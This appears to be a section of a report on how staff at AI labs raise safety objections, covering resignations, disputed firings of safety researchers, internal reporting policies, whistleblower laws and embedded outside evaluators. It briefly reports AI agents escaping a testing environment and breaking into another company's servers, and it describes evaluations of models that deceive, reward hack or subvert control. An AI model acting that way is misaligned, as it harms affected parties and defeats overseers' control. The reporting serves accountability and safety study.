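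A new rule may also have little effect outside the team it was written for. On 2 May 2025, OpenAI promised to give testers' judgment more weight. The following month, some of its staff argued that a user was dangerous, but the company decided the case did not meet its threshold for calling the police. This did not break the promise, which covered only model behaviour. The case shows that staff elsewhere in the company were still willing to object after the GPT-4o launch, although they may have known little about what had happened to the testers.

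No public data show whether staff at Google or OpenAI reported more or fewer concerns after any of these decisions. The 200 referrals are OpenAI's reports to the police. They could have come from 250 staff recommendations, of which managers accepted 80%, or from 1,000, of which managers accepted 20%. OpenAI plans to publish a Community Safety Report in 2027, according to *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026). If the report included the number of recommendations that managers rejected, outsiders could at least calculate the acceptance rate.

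## Resignations and dismissals of safety staff at AI labs, 2024 to 2026

Most of the staff who lost the arguments over Bard and the Tumbler Ridge account remain anonymous, so outsiders can't trace what they did afterwards. People who left AI labs are easier to trace because many explained their departures publicly. Some resigned after months of losing arguments. OpenAI fired others, and they and the company disagree about why.

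### OpenAI's departures in 2024

Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, resigned in May 2024. They had led a team that worked on controlling AI systems much more capable than people. In 2023, OpenAI had promised the team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. Fortune (2024) listed three earlier departures: William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left in 2024, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI had reportedly fired for leaking.

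Leike said he had been disagreeing with OpenAI's leaders. In posts quoted in Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024), he wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He also wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and had sometimes struggled to get computing power.

Leike was describing a long series of lost arguments about priorities, not one overruled objection to a release. A shortage of computing power can have much the same effect as an override, since a team that can't run its tests has fewer results on which to base an objection. The shortage is also harder for colleagues to notice than an override, because nobody has to reject a recommendation in a meeting.

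Leike joined Anthropic, a competitor, before the end of the month. By then, OpenAI had disbanded his team and announced a new Safety and Security Committee. Fortune (2024) reported that chief executive Sam Altman would lead it. Staff could have concluded that resigning prompts the company to act, or that the company would respond by putting the same leaders in charge.

Kokotajlo offered the closest thing to evidence about what happened next. That August he told Fortune (2024) of a "chilling effect" on colleagues who tried to publish research on the risks of AGI, meaning AI that can do most of the work people do. He also thought the communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over what the company considered fit to publish. But he had left in April, did not blame the effect on any particular overruled objection, and was talking about publishing research rather than warning managers.

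### Two accounts of why OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner

*OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*, by Woo and Palazzolo, was the first report of Aschenbrenner's dismissal and relied on one person with knowledge of the situation. It said OpenAI had also fired Pavel Izmailov, a researcher who had also spent time on the safety team. It was not clear what either man had leaked.

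*OpenAI #8*, by the blogger thezvi, summarises a June 2024 podcast interview in which Aschenbrenner gave his account of his firing. He said he had written a memo warning that spies, especially Chinese ones, could steal OpenAI's algorithms and its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. After a major security incident, he shared the memo with the board, and the personnel department gave him an official warning for doing so. Before firing him, the company asked about his views on safety and about his team's loyalty. He said OpenAI told him the memo was why it was firing him instead of giving him another warning.

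He says the alleged leak was a document on safety preparations that he had sent to three outside researchers for comment after removing anything sensitive. OpenAI has said that the concerns he raised did not lead to his departure.

Aschenbrenner's account is that OpenAI punished him for taking a concern past his managers to the board, while OpenAI's is that it enforced a confidentiality rule. Both could be partly true, because a company may overlook a minor breach by most employees but fire one who has annoyed its leaders. Most colleagues could not tell which account was right.

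### The exit agreements and the "Right to Warn" letter

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company or reveal that they had made the promise. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, although he expected to lose about 85% of his family's wealth.

When the press reported on the agreements that month, Altman acknowledged that the exit documents had mentioned cancelling shares but said OpenAI had never done so. The company then removed the ban on criticism from its exit documents and released former employees from it, except where the promise not to criticise was mutual.

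The agreements probably also affected people who stayed, though nobody has measured this. Someone who resigns in protest and signs one looks the same from outside as someone who left for a better job. Colleagues had only rumours about what the objector had warned of and how managers had replied.

On 4 June 2024, 13 people published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". According to Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, 11 were current or former OpenAI employees and two came from Google DeepMind. They complained that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns. They asked labs to stop banning criticism, to set up an anonymous way for staff to raise concerns with boards, regulators and independent experts, and not to retaliate against staff who went public after other methods had failed.

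Of the 13, seven gave their names and six did not:

| Signers | Named | Anonymous |
|---|---|---|
| Former OpenAI employees | 5 | 2 |
| Current OpenAI employees | 0 | 4 |
| Current or former Google DeepMind employees | 2 | 0 |

All the signers who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names, while most of those who had left gave theirs. This is consistent with current staff fearing a penalty, but the group is very small and excludes everyone who decided not to sign.

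Platformer criticised the letter's signers for giving few details. More detail would have made the letter more useful to outsiders, but it could have identified the anonymous signers or breached the confidentiality agreements the letter was about.

### The resignations of autumn 2026

OpenAI's staff were still raising concerns two years later. In July 2026 the company revealed that a group of its AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, had escaped from a testing environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, an AI company. That month, more than 1,300 employees of leading labs signed a letter calling for tools to slow automated AI development. By one count, 394 of them worked at OpenAI.

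Only four people then working at OpenAI signed the "Right to Warn" letter in 2024, far fewer than signed the later letter. The comparison is loose because the company had grown much larger and the later letter was much safer to sign. It criticised no particular employer, hundreds of colleagues signed it too, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, later said he favoured voluntary steps to slow down. The increase is still some evidence that the 2024 departures did not permanently silence OpenAI's staff.

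On 7 September Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years researching how to train AI models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced that he was leaving Anthropic. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) quoted him as saying, "Neither company is acting responsibly." He thought that OpenAI's staff had not grasped what was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff had but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they trusted no rival to be as careful.

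Coxon objected to the company's whole strategy, which no launch meeting would have reconsidered. He did not describe an objection that his managers had rejected.

Two senior colleagues then publicly backed parts of his warning without resigning. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's alignment science lead, wrote that "Jacob is correct here" and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote in a personal capacity that senior employees at AI developers are more concerned than junior ones. Seeing named colleagues agree with a critic who had just left may have encouraged some other Anthropic staff to speak up too, as in the experiments by Ng and colleagues.

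OpenAI also lost safety leaders. Digital Market Reports (2026) reported that by early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had resigned and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when it needs to.

The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* reports that Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, also left, after a reorganisation merged the safety and research teams under one leader. The article doesn't suggest that he left in protest, but such a reorganisation can still affect how staff report risks. Evaluators who knew how Heidecke responded to bad news now have to learn how his successor does, and that successor answers to a leader who is also responsible for getting research done.

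### Whether objectors should leave

On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, published a post called *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. A month earlier, Coxon had asked researchers whether they should keep their heads down or "take this moment to call for different conditions", which people can do without resigning.

The main argument against leaving is Hirschman's: the people who care most go first, and then nobody is left to object. An invented example shows how large the loss could be. Suppose ten evaluators all notice the same problem. Three are outspoken, and each has a 60% chance of raising it. The other seven are cautious, and each has a 10% chance. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one of them raises it is

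1 − 0.4³ × 0.9⁷ ≈ 97%.

If the three outspoken people resign and the lab doesn't replace them, the chance falls to 52%. If the lab replaces them with three people who are more cautious, it is 65%.

But raising a problem only helps if someone acts on it. If managers act on half of all warnings, replacing the three outspoken evaluators with cautious ones makes the lab about 16 percentage points less likely to fix the problem. If they act on one in 20, the drop is less than two points. People who agree about the danger may therefore still disagree about whether to stay, because they have different views of how often managers listen. Someone whose last four objections all failed will find Bengio's advice more persuasive than someone who won two of their last four.

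Resigning can also change what a lab does. On 12 September, five days after Coxon's post, Altman promised to give outside evaluators more access. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) presents this as a response to safety concerns in general. Coxon's resignation may have contributed, but it is hard to say how much, because Anthropic had already taken a similar step and the Hugging Face break-in had alarmed Congress. Publicity from a resignation also fades, and an evaluator who has left cannot resign again over the ten more launches they might have seen by staying.

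The loss also depends on whom the lab hires next. The example above assumes that cautious people replace those who leave, which did not always happen at OpenAI. After 2024 the company did recruit more people with a background in outside safety work. Jasmine Wang, who had led a team at the UK government's AI Security Institute, returned to OpenAI in 2025, and Mikita Balesni, a founding member of the evaluator Apollo Research, also joined. OpenAI had fired both of them within about two years.

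### Three dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI fired Wang, Balesni and Tomek Korbak in the week of 28 September 2026. The Wall Street Journal first reported the firings on 1 October. OpenAI then said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to Forlini (2026), *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over firing of safety team members*.

All three worked on safety. Korbak and Balesni studied whether people can monitor a model by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. They also worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, for which OpenAI let two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, examine internal records. Korbak was METR's technical contact. Wang helped lead the programme that produced safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. She also coined "pacing", the term the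 July letter uses for slowing development so that safety work can catch up.

On 8 October they published a four-page letter, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, addressed to three bodies that oversee safety at the company. One was the Safety and Security Committee, which OpenAI had set up after Leike and Sutskever left. In the letter and in posts on X that day, they explained what OpenAI had told each of them:

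| Researcher | Reason the researcher reports hearing | The researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and nobody told him what he had said wrong |
| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations, which implied that he had leaked company secrets | He never shared company secrets, kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from documents |
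| Wang | Accessing an executive's email | OpenAI gave her access for recruiting and did not remove it when she asked. She opened a sensitive email by accident and told the executive within minutes |

Korbak said that he was told the reason for his dismissal only verbally and that a security guard then walked him out of the building. The three also denied leaking information for a September article in The Information about model designs that are harder to monitor. They said the article had damaged their attempts to get labs to agree on limits to such designs. They had heard another rumour, about a board-level memo, but nobody at OpenAI had raised it with them.

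They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to bring in outside auditors, to preserve people's ability to monitor its models, and to protect open discussion with outside researchers. They also wanted the company to clarify how employees may work with outside safety organisations.

OpenAI gave a different account, saying publicly on 9 October that an investigation had found the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", as ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported. It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The company told NPR that each of the three had broken its policies more than once and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. In an internal memo, a research leader praised the three, agreed with their recommendations and wrote, "We do not terminate employees for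 raising concerns."

OpenAI did not say which rules the fired safety researchers had allegedly broken or what information they had allegedly mishandled. The company did not directly answer TechCrunch's questions about which policies were involved and how it protects employees who raise concerns, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026).

### Which account the evidence supports

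OpenAI and the three researchers dispute the cause, and nobody has established that OpenAI punished them for objecting. No outside body is known to have examined the investigation. The researchers also do not describe a specific decision that went ahead over their objections, so this is not a clear case of retaliation against staff who had been overruled.

Some facts make their suspicion reasonable. All three had posted on X in September about safety or slowing development. OpenAI fired them together without warning and, according to Korbak, put nothing in writing. Balesni called the stated reasons a pretext and challenged the company to write to the three directly with any specific concerns.

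Other facts fit OpenAI's account. If calling for a slower pace had been enough to get someone fired, hundreds of other employees would have been at risk, because 394 had signed the July letter. But a company that wanted to discourage critics could fire only a few prominent ones. The reason Wang reports hearing is also unrelated to METR or safety. And a company may have legal or privacy reasons for not publishing evidence against former employees, although those would not prevent it from telling the employees themselves.

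Aschenbrenner's case resembles Korbak's and Balesni's. In both 2024 and 2026, OpenAI fired safety researchers over alleged confidentiality breaches, and the researchers replied that they had been consulting outside experts. The company may use confidentiality rules to get rid of critics. Or safety researchers may break those rules more often because their work requires them to talk to outsiders, in which case OpenAI would fire more of them even if it applied the rules equally to everyone.

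An outside reviewer could distinguish these explanations by checking how OpenAI penalized other employees for similar conduct. Suppose that over two years it caught 20 employees in other departments sending similar documents to outsiders and fired 15. Firing the three safety researchers would then look ordinary. If it had instead fired one and warned the other 19, the researchers' account would be much more plausible. METR might know whether Korbak's messages to it were unusual, but it declined to comment to NPR.

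### When colleagues can't see the reasons

The dismissals could discourage reporting even if OpenAI is completely right about what the three did, though this is an inference rather than a finding. If Korbak sent METR a particular forbidden file, colleagues who know that can avoid sending such files. But those who know only that he "mishandled sensitive information" have to guess whether the offence was sending a document, talking to METR too freely or criticising the company in public. The safe choice is to avoid all three, even though talking to METR and criticising the company in public are useful.

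The three researchers raised the same worry when they wrote that everyone at OpenAI was "left guessing where the line is". Contact with outside evaluators may suffer most, because two of the three said OpenAI had given such contact as the reason for the dismissals. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, argued that AI labs alone currently decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. Outside evaluators can check what a lab discloses only if the lab's staff answer their questions fully.

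The junior engineer with the odd log might weigh the choice this way. He is allowed to talk to an outside evaluator and thinks there is an even chance that doing so would get the problem fixed. He values a fix at 50, so the expected benefit is 25. He counts a penalty as a loss of 200 and the effort as a loss of 10. If he puts the chance of a penalty at 2%, his expected loss is 14, which is less than the benefit, so he contacts the evaluator.

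Then the lab fires someone who often spoke to the evaluator. The engineer thinks there is a one-in-three chance that the lab did so because of that contact. If so, his own call would carry a 30% risk of being fired. Otherwise the risk is still 2%. His overall risk is now about 11%, which raises the expected loss from calling to about 33. He doesn't call, even though the lab may never have objected to such calls.

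The lab in this example can easily fix the problem by publishing a rule on what staff may tell an evaluator, with a few examples. It can still keep the fired employee's file private. If the engineer believes the rule, his estimate returns to 2%. OpenAI's research leader agreed with the three researchers' recommendations, which included such a rule, but the engineer would still need to know what the rule is.

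How much colleagues respond this way is uncertain. Snoep-Delleman et al. detected no such effect among Dutch workers, but few of those workers would have seen someone lose a job over contact with an outside body.

Public warnings about a chilling effect can also add to it. Wang wrote that the message to those still at OpenAI was "raise concerns or work closely with outside safety groups, and you could be next". She may be right, and staff may need to hear it, but an employee who had believed the company's explanation could become afraid after reading her post. Her account could change behaviour whether or not it is accurate, like the stories of reprisal that spread at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

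### What OpenAI's remaining staff did next

There is little public evidence of what the remaining staff did. The three researchers said their former colleagues had become afraid to speak, and Wang said people inside the company were hearing vague rumours meant to discredit them. They presumably heard this from friends there, but they are parties to the dispute and no longer work at the company. Forlini reported that staff at OpenAI were debating the firings, which suggests that at least some were still willing to discuss them.

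No published survey or count of concerns covers the weeks before and after the firings. Robinson's resignation can't substitute for that data, because it became public at about the same time and he criticised the company's culture as a whole. An absence of public protest from current staff wouldn't reveal much either, since employees would stay silent whether they were frightened or thought OpenAI had been right.

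Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reported on 31 October that 20 Democrats in the House of Representatives had asked Altman to protect whistleblowers and keep a pause on OpenAI's models until independent oversight exists. Reports to the FAA about Boeing multiplied when Congress and the press were paying attention. Similar attention to OpenAI could lead staff to report more concerns outside the company, even if they said less to their managers.

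The three researchers' fear that OpenAI would use the firings as an excuse to end its work with METR has not come true. In November, the company announced agreements with METR and three other outside evaluators. These agreements give staff more opportunities to talk to evaluators, but the firings may have made staff less willing to do so.

METR could help measure the effect by counting how many OpenAI employees approach it without an invitation, and how often people it interviews ask for a lawyer or a manager to be present. Simply comparing these counts with the summer's would be misleading because METR's access changed in November. It would be better to compare OpenAI with Anthropic, where METR also has staff with employee-like access and no such dismissals are publicly known. If OpenAI's employees approached METR much less often than Anthropic's, despite similar access and similar numbers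 of incidents, that would be some evidence that the firings had made them wary.

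## Reporting channels and dissent records open to an overruled employee

Suppose the invented evaluator works at OpenAI. On Monday the executive overruled her request for more tests and kept the Thursday release, without breaking any law or clear rule in the company's safety framework. She still thinks the release is a mistake, but she isn't reporting wrongdoing. She could go to the company's own reporting channels, a government body or an outside evaluator, though most of these routes are meant for reports of wrongdoing.

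### Two tracks at OpenAI

OpenAI (2026) revised its Raising Concerns Policy on 12 January 2026. The policy covers everyone who works for the company, including interns and contractors, and treats misconduct and AI safety concerns differently:

| | Misconduct | AI safety concern |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Breaches of law or company policy, including intentional breaches of AI safety policies | Any good-faith concern that a model or product could cause harm |
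| Who handles it | An investigation team, after a check for conflicts of interest | The Compliance team, with subject experts |
| Question they ask | Did someone break a law or policy? | Are the right people deciding, with sufficient information? |
| First reply | Normally within two business days | No deadline |
| Later reply | An update within 30 days, barring extenuating circumstances | Notice when the review ends, with no deadline |

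Her objection fits the second column. The policy lists gaps in launch processes and emerging risks from new capabilities as examples of safety concerns, and it specifies that a safety review is not a formal investigation.

Whether the review could help her depends on how compliance interprets "sufficient information." The executive knew that most of the tests were on an earlier version, so compliance could conclude that he understood and accepted the gap, and close the matter because the right person made an informed decision. It could also conclude, as she argues, that nobody can make an informed decision without the missing results. The policy supports either reading. Compliance also has to consult experts, and at a small lab the people who know most about network-attack tests may be the evaluator and her own team.

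If Compliance agrees with the overruled employee, it can take the issue to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. An objection sent to senior leaders may go back to the person who rejected it. The board committee would be a new audience, but the employee can't require Compliance to take the issue there, and the policy describes no appeal.

The lack of a deadline is a serious problem before a launch. Even on the faster misconduct track, acknowledging a report would take up Tuesday and Wednesday. If a safety review took two weeks, the same time she requested for the tests, it would end after customers had the model.

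A report that the lab failed to comply with the Preparedness Framework counts as a safety concern, while a report of an *intentional* violation of safety policies counts as misconduct. An employee who sees that the lab skipped a required test usually can't tell whether someone did it on purpose, but that distinction may determine whether she gets a reply within 30 days.

Under the policy, overruled employees should consider whether the decision had good intentions, sound reasoning and real debate behind it. If it did, "disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong". This is sensible advice for a company that makes many contested decisions, but it could also discourage the evaluator from escalating. The executive listened and gave a reason, so his decision would probably pass that test even if the model turned out to be dangerous.

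### What OpenAI promises her and forbids her

OpenAI bans retaliation against anyone who reasonably believes that a safety concern needs more attention, so the evaluator is protected without having to allege a violation. The ban covers subtle penalties such as isolating someone, but not "honest feedback or performance management". Some exception like this has to exist, because otherwise nobody who had raised a concern could get a bad review. But people who had filed non-concurrences at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission reported bad reviews more often than any other penalty, so the exception covers the cases where employees and managers are most likely to disagree.

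She can report anonymously through the company's Integrity Line, but anonymity would do little to protect her. She argued for a delay in front of the whole launch meeting, so anyone who reads an anonymous report on the same subject will guess who wrote it. Anonymity would better protect the junior engineer, who has said nothing so far.

The policy also lets her contact outside authorities, including regulators, police, Congress and the California Attorney General, without telling the company first. The company's promise goes further than most laws because she needs only a good-faith concern. An agency may still be unable to act on her letter if no law requires the tests she wants.

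Outside evaluators and journalists are not on that list. The policy's examples of misconduct include unauthorised disclosure to third parties, including leaks to the media. In a short statement published with the policy, OpenAI (2026) adds that confidentiality agreements still bar current and former staff from revealing trade secrets, except in legally protected disclosures. Test results for an unreleased model could easily count as confidential, so she needs to know who is authorised to receive them before she shares them.

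### What the other labs publish

In December 2025, Anthropic published a policy on reporting suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a non-profit that supports whistleblowers in the industry, examined it in *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025). Reports go to the company's Responsible Scaling Officer, or to its president if they concern the officer's behaviour. Staff can report anonymously through an outside company's software. The policy bans retaliation, and Anthropic promises to use internal and external reviews to monitor how well the policy works.

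That channel would probably not cover the evaluator's case if she worked at Anthropic, because she does not allege a breach of the framework. It would cover her case if she could point to a sentence in the framework that required tests on the final version. The officer might then be judging a release he had helped to approve, and it is unclear whether the report would count as being about his own conduct and so go to the president instead.

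Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* lists two more channels: an emergency alert system for harmful uses of its services and a general forum for concerns and suggested safety improvements. The forum would suit her objection, but its usefulness depends on whether someone with authority over the release reads the objection before Thursday.

When AIWI wrote about Anthropic's policy, it found that Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and the French lab Mistral had published either no whistleblowing policy or only fragments of one. Google, Meta and Microsoft publish general codes of conduct that tell staff to report violations and forbid retaliation, but an evaluator who thinks a lawful decision was unwise has no violation to report. These companies may have better internal rules for safety objections, but outsiders can't assess them.

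AIWI's *AI Companies* rates six labs on how much they disclose, without judging whether their systems are any good. Microsoft is not among them.

| Level of disclosure | Labs that reach it |
|---|---|
| 0: the lab discloses that a policy exists | OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Meta, Google DeepMind, Mistral |
| 1: the policy and reporting system are public | OpenAI |
| 2: the lab publishes evidence of how well the system works | None |

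AIWI's table does not list Anthropic as meeting Level 1, although AIWI welcomed the company's policy as an improvement in transparency. This is probably because the policy covers only one kind of report or because AIWI had not updated the table.

Employees would learn the most about whether reporting works from Level 2. AIWI suggests that labs publish how many reports they receive, how they resolve them, how satisfied the reporters were, and what share of them later left the company. It cites a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies in which 54% published some statistics on whistleblowing cases, so the request is not unusual. An overruled employee would benefit most from knowing how often a safety review changed a decision or led to more tests, a figure AIWI doesn't list. If OpenAI published that Compliance had reviewed 40 safety concerns and that ten had led to some change, she could estimate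 her chances of prompting a change at about one in four instead of guessing from office stories.

Labs differ in how they respond to requests to publish their whistleblowing policies. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reports that one AI company answered the campaign for published policies with a cease-and-desist letter. AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, declined to name the company.

### California's law for staff who handle catastrophic risk

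California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Its whistleblower section protects "covered employees", whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. The evaluator almost certainly qualifies. The junior engineer may not qualify if his job is to keep the training software running, even though he noticed the odd log. Transformer notes that an earlier bill, which the governor vetoed, defined employees more broadly.

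A covered employee can report to the state Attorney General, a federal authority, her superiors, or a colleague with power to investigate or fix the problem. The law protects her if she has reasonable cause to believe either that the developer has broken the Act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk.

A risk counts as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve the model doing one of a few listed things, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control. The evaluator tests whether the model can help a person break into networks. On a natural reading, the definition excludes a model that only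 advises a human hacker, however much damage the hacker does.

The other ground for protection, reporting a legal violation, may help her more. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, so a developer that violates its own framework can be breaking the law. If the framework promised tests on the final version, complaining that they were skipped would count as reporting a violation. A lab that describes its testing vaguely therefore leaves its evaluators less protected, as well as giving itself more freedom.

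Large developers must also run an internal channel through which covered employees can report these matters anonymously. The developer must update the reporter monthly on its investigation and response, and share the reports and its responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter. These requirements keep a qualifying report from going unanswered and bring it to the board, but too slowly to affect a release only days away.

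### Other laws, in force and proposed

Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, explain that most US state laws protect only people who report legal violations. They name New York as the exception because its general labour law also protects employees who reasonably believe that an employer's practice poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. New York's RAISE Act, as signed in December 2025, has no whistleblower section, so staff there depend on the general labour law.

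Illinois is arguably a second exception. Since 2025, its Whistleblower Act has protected employees who disclose a substantial and specific danger in good faith. This protection doesn't depend on SB 315, the state's new frontier AI law. An evaluator in Chicago may therefore have broader protection than one in San Francisco, where many more evaluators work.

The proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would apply a similar standard across the country. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025, and in June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill. As of August 2026, Congress had passed neither. The proposal would protect reports made inside the company as well as to the government, and would bar employers from using contracts signed in advance to force disputes into private arbitration. The defence-bill version would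 also cover contractors.

Sayidali and colleagues argue that courts have not read "substantial and specific danger" as requiring a catastrophe. The word "specific" could still be a problem for the evaluator, because her complaint is that the lab doesn't know how dangerous the model is, and a court might see that as a gap in knowledge instead of a danger. The table applies each rule to four allegations she might make. The answers are interpretations, because courts have had little chance to rule on these questions.

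| What she alleges | OpenAI's safety track | SB 53 | Proposed federal act |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lab has not retested the final version | Covered | Probably not | Unclear |
| The final version could help criminals shut down a hospital network | Covered | Probably not, if people direct the attack | Probably |
| The final version could do so by itself and endanger more than 50 lives | Covered | Probably | Probably |
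| The lab broke a testing rule in its published framework | Covered | Yes | Depends on the danger |

Her situation on Monday fits the first row. Only the company's own policy clearly covers it, and the company can revise that policy. Her situation would fit a lower row only if she had the results the executive decided not to wait for.

The EU's Whistleblower Directive protects people who report breaches of EU law, including the AI Act. An employer that receives an internal report must acknowledge it within seven days and give feedback within three months. Transformer reported in late 2025 that the EU had launched a tool for sending AI concerns securely to regulators. The European Commission's AI Office runs the tool.

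An evaluator in Dublin might have a better case than one in California. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks, so she could argue that tests on an earlier version don't meet this requirement. The European appendix to OpenAI's policy protects good-faith reports of possible breaches even when it is uncertain how the law applies. According to the appendix, EU law may also protect someone who goes to the media or a civil society group, for example if an earlier report led to no appropriate action within the legal time limit, or if they reasonably believe the public is in imminent danger. Being overruled is not enough by itself, because a court could decide that a considered refusal was appropriate action.

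All of these protections apply only after an employee has been penalized, and the employee has to show that the penalty was connected to the report. Sayidali and colleagues describe an OpenAI safety executive who lost her job in January 2026, within weeks of objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. The company said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies, and that the dismissal had nothing to do with her objections. Her coworkers can't tell who is right, and a law that would let her win in court three years later might do little to change what they conclude in the meantime.

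### Speaking to an outside evaluator

Labs have recently brought in outsiders who could hear an objection. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that the company had begun to give a METR team access much like an employee's. Six people got company equipment and office space, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, though it can require redactions.

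METR's first major report under the arrangement, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions, and it had the right to reveal that it had relied on redacted material. An employee who gives METR a worrying test result could therefore influence its conclusion without the public ever learning the result. That may suit her, since the details could identify her, but colleagues who read the report would not find out that her concern had made a difference.

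OpenAI followed in November with four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce (OpenAI, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months, with access limited to an agreed scope. The team will examine whether models try to subvert the methods people use to align and control them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well the company's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing the intended task.

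These scopes suit the junior engineer better than the evaluator. If his odd log entry is a sign that a model behaves differently when it doesn't detect a test, that is almost exactly what Apollo and Transluce are looking for. Neither has described a scope that covers the evaluator's question about network attacks. The pilots are also short, so an employee overruled next summer may find that the assessors have gone, unless OpenAI renews the agreements.

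In September, Sam Altman had promised evaluators "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found OpenAI's pilot much more restrictive. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) reached the same conclusion but praised the choice of evaluators and pointed out that OpenAI had invited them voluntarily.

It is less clear how freely staff may speak to the assessors than what the assessors may see. OpenAI's protocols for the assessors have a part on employee discussions and attestation, so the company expects conversations to happen. An overruled employee needs to know whether she can start one herself, without a manager's permission, and on a subject the assessor didn't ask about. The January policy protects reports to government bodies but treats unauthorised disclosure to third parties as misconduct,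 so she takes a risk by approaching an assessor unless the newer protocols authorise it. Given the dispute over whether OpenAI dismissed safety researchers for their contact with outside groups, she would be wise to get that authorisation in writing.

A METR employee with a desk in Anthropic's office can hear about a disagreement informally, such as at lunch. AIWI thinks evaluation partners may also be able to use Anthropic's channel for reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, though it had not yet confirmed this. If so, an evaluator who learned of a breach from a worried employee might be able to report it without naming her. An employee whose objection doesn't allege a breach still needs to know that she is allowed to discuss it with an evaluator.

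*The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), an opinion piece by AIWI's founder and two co-authors, argues that a company under a voluntary regime shares only what it wants to. By then, labs had signed a White House accord, which President Trump called "morally binding", that commits them to work with outside auditors or evaluators. Voluntary access still has some value here because Apollo negotiated the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. If OpenAI kept staff from talking to Apollo, Apollo could presumably report that, and OpenAI would suffer some damage to its reputation. But Apollo can report only the obstacles it notices, and it would have no record of an employee who never called.

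### Whether lab staff trust the channels

AIWI interviewed current and former staff of leading AI companies and reports that a large share did not know of, or did not understand, their company's internal reporting system. Some suspected that reporting would achieve nothing or make their working lives harder. One person in an earlier AIWI survey expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". Another felt uncomfortable even asking about the reporting procedures. A former insider told AIWI that managers would automatically learn if someone took the training on those procedures.

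These comments resemble what nuclear and aviation staff said in their own surveys, but AIWI gives no figures, so the comments don't show how common such views are. AIWI is also campaigning for better protection, and people with bad experiences are more likely to talk to it.

A larger survey, which AIWI developed with Coventry University, is under way for staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. It covers what concerns people could raise, what stops them and how companies evaluate concerns. AIWI has promised a report, but no results are public yet. AIWI will not compare companies, which should make people more willing to answer but prevents the most interesting comparison, between labs that have visibly overruled or dismissed objectors and labs that have not.

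*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a Movchan Agency survey in which 82% of AI workers said they had kept quiet about a safety, capability or accuracy concern in an internal meeting because speaking felt professionally risky, and 54% said they had done so more than once. When asked why, 42% said they feared being blacklisted in the industry and 40% said they feared losing shares in their company.

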